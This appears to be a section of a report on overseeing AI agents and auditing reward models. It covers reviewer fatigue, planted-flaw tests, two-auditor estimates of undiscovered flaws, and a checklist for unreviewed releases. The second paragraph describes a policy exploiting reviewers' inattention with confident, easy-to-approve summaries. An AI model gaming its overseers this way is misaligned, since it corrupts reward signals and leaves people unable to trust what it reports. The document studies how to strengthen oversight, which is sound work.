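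### When reviewing makes reviewers worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent gets harder the more it is used. When an agent does most of the work, its overseer gets less practice at the task and knows less about the current case. Repeated requests for approval cause fatigue, and long runs of good results make careful reading seem pointless. When the agent fails, the overseer is poorly prepared to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

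The effect could also get into a reward model. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, a tired reviewer's quick approvals become training data, and the reward model learns to favour confident summaries that are easy to approve. A policy can then exploit the reviewer's inattention by producing such summaries, which encourage still quicker approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Better explanations won't solve the problem either, they argue, because explanations can be wrong, can create unjustified trust, and don't reduce exhaustion.

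Decades of research on automation support the claim that people monitor reliable systems poorly. The evidence that AI use causes lasting harm is less convincing, and includes self-reports and early measurements of brain activity. The practical advice applies even without lasting harm, because people can miss defects in a single session.

That advice includes having reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the agent's, moving them between tasks, and separating them from anyone who benefits from an approval. An organisation can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, although this is workplace surveillance and reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. The most direct check is planting known errors in the agents' output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers who miss them can be given a break or more training.

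### Stopping after a test with planted flaws

Planted flaws can also show when a search has been thorough enough. Suppose a developer plants 60 flaws in a reward model and the audit team finds them all. If the team misses each flaw independently with probability m, it finds all 60 with probability (1 − m)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

A team with a miss rate above 4.9% would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 60 planted flaws, so if the team finds them all, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate for flaws of this kind is below about 5%. If the team misses one of the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%. To get the limit below 1%, the team would have to find every one of 299 planted flaws.

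The limit applies to the miss rate, not to the number of flaws left. If the team has found 200 natural flaws of the same kind, a miss rate of 4.9% would leave about 200 × 0.049 / 0.951 = 10 undiscovered. Whether ten is acceptable depends on how much harm each could do.

The phrase "of this kind" matters most when auditors share a blind spot. Suppose 70% of natural flaws resemble the planted ones, and the team misses 5% of those. The other 30% are flaws that nobody thought to plant, such as a preference for one model's writing style, and every auditor tends to miss them. If the team misses 80% of these, its overall miss rate is

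0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 27.5%.

At that 5% rate, the team would still get a perfect result on the planted test about one time in twenty, and far more often if it were better at finding familiar flaws. Planting more familiar flaws would not reveal the problem.

Near-copies also make the result look stronger than it is. If the 60 flaws are five versions each of 12 underlying flaws, and finding one version means finding all five, the test has only 12 independent results, and the limit is then 22%. A developer should therefore vary the planted flaws and take some from people who did not build the auditors or from failures in real use.

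### Estimating what two auditors have left

Another test needs no planted flaws. Two auditors search the same reward model separately, and the developer compares their lists. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 30 imply a total of 60. In general,

estimated total = (first auditor's finds × second auditor's finds) / finds in common = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

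Together they found 50 different flaws (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten of the estimated 60 remain undiscovered. Even if the assumptions hold, chance alone makes the 95% range for the total roughly 50 to 70.

The formula assumes that the second auditor is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first auditor found it. This assumption fails if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard.

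| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First auditor finds | 70%, or 35 | 10%, or 5 | 40 |
| Second auditor finds | 55%, or 27.5 | 5%, or 2.5 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 19.25 | 0.25 | 19.5 |

The auditors work independently within each group, yet their lists look almost the same as those in the first example. The formula gives a total of about 62, so a developer would expect about 11 undiscovered flaws when there are actually about 50. If neither auditor could find any of the hard flaws, the lists would contain no evidence of them.

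If the second auditor copies findings from the shared record, the overlap between the two auditors' findings grows and the estimate falls. The estimate rises if the blue team sends the second auditor to areas the first hasn't searched, because their findings then overlap less. The developer therefore needs a separate trial in which both auditors search the same areas without seeing each other's results.

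A random check by people can reveal flaws that both agents miss. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen answers that the agents passed and finds no errors, the error rate among answers the agents passed is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the reviewer would recognise every error. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of silent defects. If the reviewer catches errors at that rate, the limit rises to about 2.5%. Planting known errors in the sample would help estimate the actual reviewer's catch rate, though people can also miss the same kinds of errors as the agents.

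All these results apply only to the version tested, so each repair calls for new tests.

### Checks before a repair goes live unreviewed

A team that wants to release some repairs without human review could run each repair through the following checks in order and send it to a person as soon as it fails one. The sequence combines separate findings and proposals, and is untested as a whole.

1. Check that people have approved automatic release for this class of case and that a rollback would undo any harm. A repair that changes a norm, a threshold or the record of what auditors have covered always goes to a person.
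2. Confirm the original flaw with a test that someone fixed before the search began, such as a program or a set of correct answers. If the verdict depends on an opinion about tone or tact, a person should decide.
3. Get a second verdict from an auditor that has a different base model and cannot see the first verdict. A disagreement sends the repair to a person, but agreement is not enough to skip the remaining checks.
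4. Run the regression tests, and compare every change in score with a limit set in advance.
5. Attack the repaired reward model again, including with the short training runs that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, and measure side effects as well as the quality of the answers.
6. Check the process itself by mixing known bad repairs into the queue. If it rejects 59 out of 59, the rate at which it accepts bad repairs of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence.
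7. Release the repair to a small share of the traffic, with an automatic rollback if results worsen. Have people review a random sample of the accepted repairs, with planted errors among them, and suspend automatic release for that class if they find a bad one that the process let through.
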